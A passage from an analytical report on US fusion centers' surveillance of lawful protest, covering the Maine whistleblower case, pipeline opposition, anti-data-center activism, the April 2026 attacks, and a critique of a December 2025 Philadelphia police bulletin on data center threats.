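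The Brennan Center adds that the Austin center reported on a meditation circle and on candlelight vigils, and shared such reports with agencies including the CIA. BlueLeaks files show that its analysts also followed Women's Marches, a pro-Trump march, and protests by both sides of the abortion debate. This range makes bias against one movement less likely and suggests that almost any political gathering could be monitored.

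The center also received 128 reports of threats to schools. In one case, a counselor reported a person who had a detailed plan for a mass shooting and access to weapons, and police took the person into custody for a mental health evaluation. The Austin Chronicle had earlier reported that about 800 liaison officers sent the center such reports. Some were civilians who had signed nondisclosure agreements, including security staff at hotels, malls and semiconductor companies.

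Other liaison reports described a train passenger who had started wearing tunics and an "Arabic style hat", and someone photographing a theater from across the street. Analysts did not turn either tip into a formal suspicious activity report, so the vetting stopped at least some bad tips. But a Juneteenth festival still appeared in the bulletins, despite whatever review they went through.

### What the Maine files showed

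The Maine center's bulletins contained other weak claims besides the brick rumor. The center sent police a teenager's TikTok video, made up entirely of other people's tweets, as a source of tactics for interfering with the National Guard during riots. In *MIAC Shadow Report*, Cushing, LeComte and colleagues (2022) describe a warning about paid protesters that drew on FBI documents citing an obviously satirical website. They want the Maine Information and Analysis Center closed, but their complaint about sourcing is similar to the Brennan Center's.

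Much of the center's work had nothing to do with politics. The Sun Journal found requests for help with crimes ranging from an attempted murder to the theft of a $300 stuffed penguin from a highway service plaza. In the attempted murder case, police in Caribou asked the center to check whether the suspect had driven through any tolls.

Michael Sauschuck, Maine's public safety commissioner, acknowledged that the center collected information on people not involved in crime. He said anyone with an internet connection and access to social media could find the same material. That is a fair answer to a charge of secret spying, but Loder's lawsuit was partly about police records that an officer can search years later for the name of someone who attended a rally, which a public notice about the rally doesn't allow.

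### The Loder case

Loder moved to the center as a detective in 2012, and later that year the state police lent him to the local Joint Terrorism Task Force. In November 2017 a supervisor asked him to join the center's weekly calls and share relevant information from his task force work. Loder objected that this would be illegal. The supervisor then told him by email to share the information in line with FBI policy. In March 2018 the supervisor said there was no reason to think the task force assignment would end. Two months later the state police ended it and called Loder back to the center.

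In his lawsuit, Loder alleged that the center kept what amounted to a registry of gun owners and collected information on the staff of a summer camp for Israeli and Arab teenagers. He also alleged that it gathered information on opponents of a power line and passed it to Central Maine Power, the company behind the project.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Summary Judgment* (2022), Loder applied for a detective job in another unit after several months of leave, but the state police chose someone else. He then asked to return to the rank of trooper, and they agreed. He may have felt he had little choice, but the Brennan Center's description of him as a trooper "who was demoted after blowing the whistle" omits that he requested the demotion himself.

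Most of his claims never reached a jury. In March 2021 the court dismissed those based on the federal Privacy Act, due process and state firearms laws. In August 2022 it rejected his First Amendment claim, ruling that he had complained as an employee rather than as a private citizen. It also rejected his claim about the detective job, because different managers had made that decision and the other candidate had more relevant experience. The only remaining claim was that his removal from the task force violated Maine's whistleblower law.

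At trial, the supervisors testified that Loder had raised his concerns only after hearing about the transfer. The state's lawyer said that no other witness had supported those concerns. On December 2, 2022, after more than five hours of deliberation, the jury found that the state police had retaliated against Loder for whistleblowing and awarded him $300,000, the Bangor Daily News (2022) reported. The jury did not have to decide whether he was right about the records.

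Whether he was right depends largely on a database called the activity report. State police testified that it was a record management system, not an intelligence database, so Part 23 did not apply to it. Loder's lawyer, Cynthia Dill, told the jury that police could search it by name to see when someone had gone to a protest or bought a gun. If the state police are right about the law, the strictest federal rule does not cover a searchable file that includes people not suspected of anything. After the verdict, the state police promised an outside review of whether Part 23 applied and whether they were keeping material they should not have, according to Maine Public's *After illegal spying allegations, Maine State Police to seek outside review* (2022).

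BlueLeaks did not settle the matter either. The Brennan Center says the leaked records "substantiated" Loder's complaints, but the Sun Journal found that they did not directly confirm his specific allegations. The Sun Journal's reading is more careful, because the leak consisted mainly of bulletins for other police. These confirm that the center monitored protests but reveal little about what it kept in its own databases or told a power company.

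### Opponents of pipelines and power lines

Loder's allegation about Central Maine Power is the part of his case closest to the later disputes over data centers. The company wanted to build a line to carry electricity from Quebec to Massachusetts. Residents objected to a large project near them, and the company had a commercial interest in knowing what they planned.

Activists in Oregon similarly alleged in a lawsuit that the state's fusion center had for years helped surveil environmental groups, community organizers and Native American tribes that opposed Jordan Cove, a proposed $10 billion gas pipeline and export terminal. They said the center had worked closely with a task force that included a sheriff's office unit funded entirely by Pembina, the company seeking to build the pipeline. They also accused the center of coordinating with a public relations firm that Pembina had hired to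 monitor its opponents and turn the public against them.

These are the plaintiffs' allegations, which the Brennan Center summarizes in its 2022 study, but emails support some of them. In messages that *The Guardian* obtained in 2019, the sheriff's office wrote that it had kept its promise to monitor turnout at a rally on the fusion center's behalf, even though nothing linked the event to crime. The fusion center's analysts also filed reports on environmental advocates and local business owners who had interrupted a 2018 chamber of commerce meeting to criticize the chamber for taking an oil company's donations. Interrupting a meeting may break a local rule, but it does not seem to warrant reports from a counterterrorism network.

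The Oregon case had precedents. During the 2016 protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline, North Dakota's fusion center and the pipeline company's security contractor belonged to the same police task force. The Brennan Center lists similar arrangements between fusion centers and fossil fuel companies in Oklahoma, Texas and Nebraska.

Fusion centers have a reasonable case for including companies. A pipeline operator may be the first to notice a cut fence or a valve that has been tampered with, and it needs to know if someone is planning an attack. But the company also benefits when police treat its critics as a security problem, whether or not any of them intends violence, so a center needs some way to check what the company says about them.

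### The Brennan Center's 2022 proposals

On December 15, 2022, two weeks after the Loder verdict, the Brennan Center published its study by Michael German, Rachel Levinson-Waldman and Kaylana Mueller-Hsia. They concluded that fusion centers had repeatedly monitored lawful protest and that there was little evidence that the centers had helped stop terrorism or solve serious crime.

A San Jose police spokesperson publicly contradicted a fusion center's claim to have helped arrest a man who had threatened to shoot up a mall, and the center's director later acknowledged that it was very hard to connect a specific report to an arrest. German and his coauthors also point out that police solved just over half of murders in 2020, down from as many as 70 percent in the 1980s. This is much weaker evidence about fusion centers, since many other things changed in those decades.

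One example in the study counts in the centers' favor. Before the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, fusion centers reportedly warned federal agencies about social media posts in which far-right militants appeared to be preparing for violence. FBI and DHS leaders ignored the warnings. The study suggests that the agencies may have grown used to discounting poor reports from the centers, or that bias led them to dismiss the warnings. Open-source monitoring had picked up a real threat, so a ban on reading public posts would be a mistake. However, most of the entries on the Austin and Northern California lists did not point to planned violence.

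The proposals relied mainly on federal funding to influence the centers. DHS would trace its grants to their final use and judge centers on the accuracy and relevance of their reports instead of the quantity. Its civil rights office would review each center that receives DHS resources, including its bulletins, at least once every three years, and a center would have to comply to keep its grants. These reviews would have closed much of the gap in Part 23 because they would have covered bulletins that name no one.

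The coauthors also asked Congress for a special inspector general with a two-year term, followed by a permanent oversight office. The office would be able to order the removal of unreliable reports from federal systems, suspend a center's access to them or cut off its funding. If Congress was slow, the president could set up the office by executive order. The plan's weakness is that states and localities already paid most of the centers' costs, so a state willing to give up the grants and the federal data could refuse the inspections. Few states would do so lightly, since fusion centers depend largely on federal intelligence to be useful.

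### Reform in Maine

Maine had tightened its rules somewhat before the leak. The governor's 2006 order creating the center gave it a three-member advisory board. The board met sporadically, and its members had no fixed terms. In 2019 the state police expanded the board, which now has 11 members, mostly from government and law enforcement. They also published the center's privacy policy and added regular audits of a random sample of its reports.

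State Representative Charlotte Warren wanted to close the center. She had first proposed legislation against it in 2015, and told The Intercept (2021) that her constituents did not want to pay state police "to spy on citizens". Sauschuck testified that the public would be less safe without the center, according to the Bangor Daily News (2021). On June 14, 2021, the House voted 88 to 54 for Warren's bill, and the Senate rejected it 29 to 6 the same day, according to another Bangor Daily News article (2021).

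Neither side had good evidence about results. The center's director, Lieutenant Michael Johnston, told lawmakers and reporters in 2020 that the center had no formal way to measure how often its information led to a prosecution or prevented a crime (Bangor Daily News (2020)). Its budget was more than $800,000 a year. Police, especially in small departments, testified that they relied on the center, and they are in a position to know. But their need for help identifying suspects does not justify keeping a list of racial justice rallies.

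Lawmakers did pass a milder bill that June. It requires the center to report each year on the types of cases it handles and to include its two most recent privacy audits. Cushing and colleagues call it the first law in the country to make a fusion center report to a legislature. They consider it inadequate because the board that audits the center includes the center's own leaders, and because the audits sample documents without examining databases or analytic tools. The first report, in April 2022, disappointed some lawmakers. Representative Bill Pluecker said it met "neither the word nor the intent" of the law, according to the Press Herald.

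The Maine Information and Analysis Center's audit from the second half of 2025 found no evidence that the center had violated its privacy policy. This offers some reassurance about the sampled records. But an audit of compliance with the policy cannot show whether the policy itself allows too much.

A second attempt to close the center, which Governor Janet Mills's administration again opposed, failed in June 2023 (Bangor Daily News (2023); LegiScan's *ME LD1290* (2023)). Critics also backed a bill to put an auditor for the center in the attorney general's office. It would also have made information the center shared with private entities a public record, so that residents could learn what a utility or pipeline company had received about them. The bill passed both chambers but died when the legislature's term ended in December 2024, according to BillTrack50's *ME LD1492* (2023).

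Representative Grayson Lookner, its sponsor, tried again in 2025 with support from both parties. At a hearing that February, York County Sheriff William King, speaking for the Maine Sheriffs Association, argued that an auditor would duplicate the work of the center's privacy officer, the Bangor Daily News (2025) reported. The state police agreed but took no position on the bill. The privacy officer works for the center, whereas the auditor would have answered to the attorney general. This bill died in the Senate when the legislature adjourned on April 29, 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. The center still has its annual report but no outside auditor.

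## 2025 to spring 2026: data center opposition, attacks and new federal priorities

Before 2025, the construction disputes that involved fusion centers were mostly about gas wells, pipelines and power lines. People make some of the same complaints about data centers, including water use, noise and utility bills, and during 2025 opposition to them grew from scattered zoning fights into a national movement. In September 2025, President Donald Trump issued two directives on political violence, and some local fusion centers began to repeat their language. In April 2026, two attacks in one week gave police a concrete reason to worry about violence against people connected with AI.

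### How many people object, and why

Gallup first asked Americans about data center construction in a survey from March 2 to 18, 2026. It asked whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI technology in the United States. Forty-eight percent were strongly opposed, 23 percent somewhat opposed, 20 percent somewhat in favor and 7 percent strongly in favor, according to *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026).

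This result goes beyond the common dislike of large industrial projects near home. In the same survey, Gallup asked a similarly worded question about nuclear power plants, and only 53 percent opposed having one nearby. That figure has never passed 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001. The data center question covers only a person's own area. Someone who answered "strongly oppose" might welcome a data center two counties away, and might never attend a hearing about one.

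In April Gallup asked a web panel why they supported or opposed the data centers. Half of the opponents mentioned the centers' use of resources, chiefly water and energy, and 16 percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five worried about local quality of life, and a similar share about costs such as higher utility bills. Worries about AI itself were a minor theme, though they accounted for most of the remaining opposition. Among supporters, 55 percent mentioned jobs.

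Majorities of both parties and of every major demographic group opposed local construction, though Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be strongly opposed (56 percent to 39 percent). Opposition was highest in the Midwest and the South. It was too widespread for a police analyst to build a useful profile of a data center opponent from these figures.

The usual figures for organized opposition come from Data Center Watch, which tracks political risks to data center projects. Its summary *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* reports at least 142 opposition groups in 24 states as of spring 2025. By the end of that year, there were hundreds of groups in 42 states.

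That figure comes from Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update*, and Fortune (2026) gives the exact number as 396. The number of groups then more than doubled in three months, to 833 in 49 states at the end of March 2026. *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported 843 groups by the second quarter, in every state but Hawaii.

10a Labs, which provides research for AI companies and US tech firms, funds Data Center Watch, the source of the count (Exponent, 2025). AI tools and human analysts produced the first report (Exponent, 2025). Data Center Watch also sells its detailed reports, which are easier to sell when the threat to construction is growing. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but a jump of 437 groups in one quarter followed by a rise of 10 in the next may partly reflect better searching. A group in the count could also be anything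 from five neighbors with a web page to a statewide organization.

### Opposition through ordinary politics

These groups are known almost entirely for First Amendment activity and routine legal work. Wu's Washington Post report, *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician*, describes residents packing town halls and holding protests from Maryland to Oklahoma. Opponents also sue, collect petition signatures and challenge rules that let developers build without special approval. In one Michigan town, the developers sued after a zoning decision went against them.

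Opposition to data centers soon reached state legislatures. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts more than 300 state bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026. It also lists proposals for statewide moratoriums in 14 states, with support from both parties. Maine came within one House vote of the first statewide ban in the country. By September, some governments were restricting data centers before anyone had proposed one, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

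These methods work. According to Data Center Watch, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. The dollar figures are rough (Data Center Watch's summary for 2025 gives both $152 billion and $156 billion), and a delayed project may still go ahead. But a company can lose far more money at a zoning hearing than from vandalism, so an analyst who asks a developer about threats to its data center may hear mostly about lawful political opposition, which is a business risk and not a counterterrorism center's concern.

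In Indianapolis, residents of Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighborhood with a legacy of industrial pollution, had protested for months against a data center that the developer Metrobloks wanted to build there. Metrobloks said it had studied the noise and would manage the soil, and that the project would bring jobs and tax revenue. On April 1, 2026, opponents filled a meeting of the city's development commission, but the commission approved the rezoning. Ron Gibson, the area's city councilor, supported the decision.

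### The attacks of April 2026

At about 12:45 a.m. on April 6, someone fired roughly 13 rounds into Gibson's home while he and his eight-year-old son were inside. Neither was hurt. A note under the doormat read "no data centers", according to Fox News' *Indianapolis official's home attacked after vote in favor of controversial data center* (2026). Police called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident", and the FBI joined the investigation.

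The police gave no motive and named no suspect, and no arrest or charge seems to have been publicly reported since. The note is strong evidence that the shooting was about the data center, but it does not show whether the shooter took part in the neighborhood campaign.

Four days later, on April 10, a man attacked two places in San Francisco connected with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. At about 3:37 a.m. he threw a Molotov cocktail at neighboring houses owned by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. This account comes from an FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), which identifies the man as Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas.

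Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possession of an unregistered firearm, a term that in federal law includes firebombs. State prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder and other felonies, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026). He pleaded not guilty in the state case.

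There is much more evidence of motive in this case than in Indianapolis. Police found Moreno-Gama carrying a document that opposed AI, discussed "our impending extinction" and called for killing AI executives. It listed the names and addresses of executives, board members and investors, and he had apparently emailed a version to people at his former college. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian said prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

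Moreno-Gama's lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. In July the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though the defense was not pursuing that option then, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). A person can be psychotic and still have political convictions, so the diagnosis does not make the document irrelevant, but it does make him a poor guide to what other people with similar opinions will do.

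Police have also looked for an accomplice. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026), citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that a young woman phoned the suspect's hotel to request a late checkout for him. The call gave detectives a reason to find her, but it is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

A third incident, gunfire near Altman's home on April 12, probably does not belong on the list. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm. OpenAI said the shooting had nothing to do with Altman, while police had not said whether it was aimed at the property, according to The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026).

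Even without that incident, police had good reason to circulate a warning in April 2026. The Indianapolis shooting could have killed an official's child, and a man in San Francisco had allegedly tried to kill an executive and urged others to do the same, giving addresses that nearby officers needed to know about. But the Philadelphia bulletin on data centers dates from December 2025, so neither attack can explain it. Only the Indianapolis shooting had an evident connection to data centers. In the San Francisco case, Villalobos describes a document about human extinction and AI executives and does not mention a construction project.

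### Calls for violence online

Jordyn Abrams, a research fellow at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, believes that anti-technology posts on social media may lead to violence. Abrams's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, describes two kinds of extremist. Some want to destroy a technology such as AI or, like the "Unabomber" Theodore Kaczynski, industrial society altogether. Kaczynski's writings still influence this group. Others already belong to a violent movement and use anger about technology to support its wider aims.

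Abrams accepts that much public anger about technology comes from legitimate grievances. After the Indianapolis shooting, IBTimes UK's *Home of US Politician Supporting Data Centres Shot* cited Abrams's view that data centers were increasingly a target for extremists with anti-technology, anti-government or environmental beliefs. A police force could reasonably respond by advising operators about locks and cameras, without monitoring anyone.

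The evidence that posts lead to violence is weaker. Abrams argues from selected cases, which can show how a violent person came to certain ideas but not how many others read the same posts and did nothing. Abrams also cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among US adults. But people who tell a researcher that violence may be justified may never commit it, and an association does not establish that the fear caused the support.

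Researchers also disagree about how isolated the attackers are. The April attacks had no demonstrable ties to each other or to a shared organization, according to *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads*, an AFP story in The Straits Times. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath, objects to calling such people lone wolves because he says they are embedded in a "digital ecosystem". He connects the attacks to the vandalism of Tesla cars and dealerships in 2025. But that vandalism was a response to Elon Musk's work for the Trump administration, so it is doubtful evidence of hostility to technology.

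Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter on hostility to AI, says Moreno-Gama was radicalized by talk of human extinction, not by AI's effects on jobs or the environment. If she is right, the complaints about water and electricity that dominate the data center campaigns did not lead him to violence.

Two activist groups had contact with him online. PauseAI, which wants a temporary halt to the most advanced AI development, said a moderator on its chat server had warned him that he could be removed for advocating violence. Valerie Sizemore, a co-founder of Stop AI, said he had asked on that group's server whether he could discuss violence against AI founders. Moderators told him he would be banned for it, and he did not return. Both groups have an interest in distancing themselves from him, but if their accounts are accurate, his question about violence was a much better warning sign than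 his opinion of AI.

The poll suggests that well over 100 million American adults strongly oppose a data center in their area. Some TikTok commenters justified the April attacks. Such comments are ugly and may encourage someone, but people who approve of an attack afterward are seldom planning one.

### How the White House directives reached local centers

On September 22, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that claimed to designate antifa as a domestic terrorist organization. Three days later he issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), a broader directive on domestic terrorism and organized political violence. The Intercept's *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa* argues that a president has no power to make such a designation, and that antifa is an ideology or movement rather than a defined group.

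Local analysts at fusion centers borrow from federal documents, as they did with the Maine brick rumor, although the president does not run the centers. The Intercept obtained scores of documents circulated through the fusion center network. Many covered routine subjects such as ATM card skimmers, but some closely followed the administration's statements about the left.

The clearest example is a 28-page bulletin on antifa that the Southeast Florida Fusion Center, part of the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office, sent out about a month after the order. The bulletin was marked "for official use only" and reproduced the order in full. The center's analysts wrote that antifa's goal was the violent overthrow of the United States government. They relied heavily on right-wing sources, including the activist journalist Andy Ngo, the conspiracy theorist Jack Posobiec and an account on X called Far Left Watch.

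The analysts listed profanity directed at police among antifa's tactics. They warned that zines, or small homemade magazines, could help recruit sympathizers, and described inflatable animal costumes as propaganda to soften antifa's image. These activities are generally lawful, but an officer who relied on the bulletin might treat wearing such a costume as a sign of terrorism.

A full page of the bulletin covered the National Lawyers Guild, a left-leaning lawyers' association that sends observers to protests. The analysts called the guild antifa's legal representative and included a photograph of its observers in their lime-green hats. Xavier de Janon, the guild's director of mass defense, replied that antifa is not an organization and has no retainer agreement with anyone, and that the guild's members represent clients but the guild does not. Part 23 probably did not apply to the page because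 it was in a bulletin and not a criminal intelligence file.

Brendan McQuade, a University of Southern Maine professor who studies fusion centers, compared the document to "opposition research". The sheriff's office did not respond to The Intercept. Abigail Jackson, a White House spokesperson, called the administration's approach a "new law enforcement strategy" and said NSPM-7 was aimed at people and entities "engaged in organized political violence and domestic terrorism". She promised to fully investigate a "vast network inciting violence". Her description of the target is much narrower than the Florida bulletin's, since it would not cover a legal observer or the author of a zine. She did not defend the bulletin's sources.

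In Dallas, the influence came through court filings. In December 2025 the city's fusion center wrote a brief about the Turtle Island Liberation Front, a small left-wing group whose members federal prosecutors accused of plotting bombings in southern California. The alleged plot was a proper subject for a fusion center, but the analysts also included two pro-Palestinian groups with no apparent connection to it. They urged police to monitor extremist groups' social media from "ghost accounts", while acknowledging that none of the groups had a known presence in Dallas. A police spokesman declined to discuss the brief and said such assessments support information sharing.

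The FBI also wrote to local police directly. In a report dated January 30, 2026, it warned of violence by anarchists in Minneapolis, where crowds had been confronting federal immigration officers. It cited a self-described antifa member who had told people online to "get your guns". That statement is specific and alarming, but the FBI's wider list of warning signs included encrypted messaging, anti-government graffiti and raising money through lawful donations.

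Such lists predate NSPM-7. In July 2018, DHS and local fusion centers issued a bulletin whose indicators of anarchist violence included black and red clothing, requests for legal defense donations and taking public transportation to hide license plates. The 2025 directives may have given analysts a stronger incentive to write this way, as McQuade argues.

None of the documents The Intercept describes concerns data centers, and none shows that the antifa order or NSPM-7 caused a fusion center to write about data center critics. A connection is possible, since the Philadelphia bulletin came about three months after the directives. But the bulletin also followed a sharp rise in the number of opposition groups during the second half of 2025, which an analyst could have noticed without federal prompting. Pennsylvania's drilling bulletins came out 15 years before either directive.

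## December 2025: the Philadelphia bulletin on data centers

Four months before the shooting in Indianapolis, police analysts in Philadelphia predicted attacks on AI data centers. Their bulletin, apparently dated December 4, 2025, came from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center housed in the Philadelphia Police Department. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* made it public on June 1, 2026. The analysts had found people discussing sabotage online. They also listed boycott calls and complaints about utility bills as signs of a growing threat, which drew much of the criticism.

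### Who could read it

The passage on data centers takes up about three pages of a 13-page document and has no named author. The next section seems to come from an agency in Oregon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026), so the document may be a compilation of several agencies' work. The document was labeled "for official use only" and went to state, local and federal agencies through the national fusion center network. Many of the officers who could read it worked far from Philadelphia and could not easily judge how seriously to take a Philadelphia blog.

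The Philadelphia Inquirer could not independently verify the bulletin, but five days later an opinion column in the same newspaper, *You hate data centers. They think you could be a terrorist* (2026), described it as confirmed. The bulletin is probably genuine, because both news reports quote a police statement defending the center's work and neither mentions a denial that the center wrote it.

### The forecast

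The analysts' main judgment was that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers, which put infrastructure around Philadelphia at risk of physical attack and hacking. There were roughly 16 data centers near the city, and developers had proposed three more.

Being interested in a target is very different from planning to attack it. With so much anger about AI, at least a few violent extremists were surely interested, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could have proved the analysts wrong. A police commander would have learned more if the analysts had predicted what kind of attack to expect, where and by when.

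The analysts also expected extremists to "escalate their targeting" in order to disable data centers and, in the longer term, to hack them for information or money. Escalation implies that the targeting had already begun, but the evidence described in the two news reports doesn't include an earlier attack near Philadelphia. It is also unclear why the analysts expected extremists in particular to do the hacking, since stealing data for money is an ordinary crime that requires no political motive.

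The analysts acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans to target" data centers in the area, so an officer who read that far would know that the center had not uncovered a plot. They still expressed "medium confidence" that the region's data centers could face physical or cyber threats. In intelligence writing, a confidence level normally describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of an attack. "Medium" seems generous for the evidence they cited. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the analysts said they had relied on online news articles, a journal article and DHS reports based on open-source monitoring. They did not list any police report of an incident, tip about a particular person or warning from a data center operator.

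### The posts behind the warning

One item came from the Philly Anti-Capitalist, a blog that the analysts described as popular with "local anarchist extremist collectives". An unsigned post there called for a "Butlerian Jihad Against AI", a reference to the revolt against thinking machines in the backstory of Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. The writer urged readers to "smash the screens" and then told them three times, in capital letters, to attack. The illustration was a cartoon of an old-fashioned computer with arrows stuck in it.

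The writer clearly approved of breaking machines, and it was reasonable for an analyst to read the post. But the writer did not name a target, a date or a method, and the literal wording applied more to televisions and phones than to data centers, which have very few screens.

The analysts also cited a meme from a local Facebook account in which the speaker feels "morally obligated to sabotage AI data center infrastructure". The Intercept found other versions of the meme on Facebook and Instagram that were unrelated to any particular site. Someone who shares a popular joke about sabotage may agree with it, but sharing it is little evidence of what they intend to do.

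The comments under the meme were more troubling. According to the analysts, commenters discussed a data center that Amazon had proposed near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a "potential target". This is the only evidence described in the two news reports that connects talk of sabotage with an identifiable site. Police should look into who wrote such a comment and whether they meant it. It is unclear whether the commenters used the phrase "potential target" or the analysts chose it to describe a looser conversation.

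Berwick is also in northeastern Pennsylvania. The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center's privacy policy describes its territory as 12 counties in four states, including southeastern Pennsylvania, southern New Jersey and northern Delaware. The center's most specific lead therefore concerned a place outside its region. The lead was a good reason to alert the police around Berwick, but it was weak evidence about the danger to the 16 data centers near Philadelphia.

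The analysts' remaining, less local evidence was that white supremacists had agitated online against data centers, as had people the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", meaning those who seek violence out of a general hatred of society. Members of both groups have committed serious violence, so their interest in a new kind of target is worth knowing about. But that interest is not evidence about the residents who attend zoning hearings, and neither news report describes a link between these extremists and a local campaign.

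The analysts also mentioned a DHS report on an online image board thread in which anonymous users discussed ways to disable data centers. The Intercept likened one of the ideas to something from a science fiction movie. The Philadelphia center was passing on DHS's summary of the posts, much as Maine's center had passed on the rumor about bricks.

Elsewhere the analysts noted that internet users had recently discussed tactics ranging from hoax threats to the use of nuclear material. Because anyone with a phone can make a hoax threat but almost nobody can obtain nuclear material, such a wide range gives an officer little idea of what to expect. It would have been more useful for the analysts to say which of these tactics anyone had shown the ability to carry out.

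This evidence could support a short notice asking data center operators to check their security and report threats, but it was too thin to justify predicting that extremists would escalate. The attacks of April 2026 later showed that anger about AI and data centers could lead to violence. But both took place far from Philadelphia, and neither was an attack on a data center.

### Boycotts and utility bills as warning signs

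The analysts gave four indicators that the threat was increasing in the short term:

- protests and other First Amendment activity against data centers becoming more disruptive
- minor vandalism
- online appeals to boycott local data centers or protest against them
- widespread complaints that data centers were raising utility bills

Vandalism belongs on such a list because it is a crime, most residents never commit it, and someone who has damaged a fence at a building site may go on to do something worse. The other three indicators are mainly lawful political activity.

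The analysts' phrase "more disruptive First Amendment activity" is a confusing instruction because an officer cannot tell from it whether to worry about crimes or protected protest. The First Amendment does not protect protesters who break into a construction site, and police can arrest them. Protesters who fill a county meeting and boo the developer may be disruptive and still be within their rights. If the analysts meant "trespassing" or "blocking construction vehicles", they could have written that.

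Calls for a boycott have strong legal protection. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), a case about a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects a nonviolent political boycott even when some of its supporters use violence. Because a boycott puts pressure on a company by legal means, it is strange to treat a call for one as a step toward sabotage.

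Complaints about utility bills are the least useful indicator because so many people make them. In Gallup's March 2026 poll, seven in ten Americans opposed having a data center in their area, and cost was a common reason. A University of Pennsylvania survey in August found 61 percent opposed, according to PhillyVoice's *Task force to evaluate potential impacts of data centers in Philly* (2026).

In September about 100 people gathered outside Philadelphia's City Hall to demand a moratorium on data centers. Under the December list, online appeals for such a protest would count as an indicator. The week of the protest, Mayor Cherelle Parker ordered city departments to study the centers' effects on the environment, safety and public finances, and to say where the city should allow them. Governor Josh Shapiro had already signed an order restricting speculative projects. Both officials were acting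 on concerns that the city's police analysts had associated with extremism.

### What the rules allowed

The federal rule on criminal intelligence files, 28 CFR Part 23, probably did not apply to a bulletin that named no suspect, but its standards help show how weak the evidence was. Agencies commonly rate an item for the reliability of its source and the accuracy of its content. If neither can be judged, the item does not meet the reasonable-suspicion standard and should stay out of the database, according to the National Criminal Intelligence Resource Center. Much the same is true of an unsigned blog post or an anonymous thread, because anyone can confirm that the words are there but not whether the writer means them.

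The center therefore could not have opened a criminal intelligence file based on the blog post alone, but it was free to cite the post in a warning to police across the country. NCIRC's *28 CFR Part 23 Regulation* makes one exception for wider sharing, which lets an agency give an assessment to any official or other person when necessary to avoid "imminent danger to life or property". The Philadelphia analysts had no specific information about a plan, so they could hardly have claimed that the danger was imminent.

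In defining a domestic violent extremist, the FBI and DHS also caution that strong rhetoric, political activism or a "generalized philosophic embrace of violent tactics" may not amount to extremism and may have constitutional protection. In a later report, the FBI and DHS (2022) stated more firmly that these things alone do "not constitute violent extremism". The *Dune* post, an unsigned call to attack machines that names no target, closely fits the description of a generalized embrace of violent tactics. The comments about Berwick might go beyond that, depending on what people wrote.

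The Global Justice Information Sharing Initiative, a committee that advises the US attorney general, gave local police more detailed guidance in its 2011 *Recommendations for First Amendment-Protected Events for State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies*. The document covers how police and fusion centers should prepare for demonstrations. It is not binding, and it deals with public gatherings more than with general threat assessments, but much of its advice applies to the Philadelphia case.

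The committee advised police not to collect or share information about people solely because of the content of their speech, unless there is a reasonable law enforcement purpose, such as when the speech advocates a crime. Under this advice, the Philadelphia center could collect the post and the sabotage comments, but it would need some other reason to collect complaints about electricity prices. The committee also warned that internet sources are sometimes wrong and that officers should generally not draw conclusions from a single uncorroborated source. If a fusion center finds no threat to an event, it should send its assessment only to those with a safety role there.

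The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center's own privacy policy should also have made its analysts cautious. The version public in 2013 bars the center from seeking or keeping information about people or organizations solely because of their political views or their part in a lawful event. It also requires staff to make every reasonable effort to get information that is accurate and complete, "including the relevant context". Reporters found other copies of the sabotage meme, and mentioning them would have helped readers.

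The policy also requires a privacy officer to review and approve every analytical product before the center releases it. If the center was still following that rule in December 2025, an officer whose job was to protect civil liberties approved a list that included complaints about bills. Neither news report says whether the review took place. The privacy officer named in the 2013 version of the policy was a police chief, so the review was not very independent even then.

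Soon after obtaining a copy of the policy, Lipp (2013) complained in *Does the DVIC Fusion Center Privacy Policy Do Anything?* that its language was vague. The complaint has some merit. The center may seek any information "useful in crime analysis", which an analyst could take to include almost any post about a controversial building. The policy also bans collecting information "solely" because of someone's politics, but this leaves the same public-safety loophole as the DHS guidelines did during the Occupy protests.

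### Why a common complaint is a poor indicator

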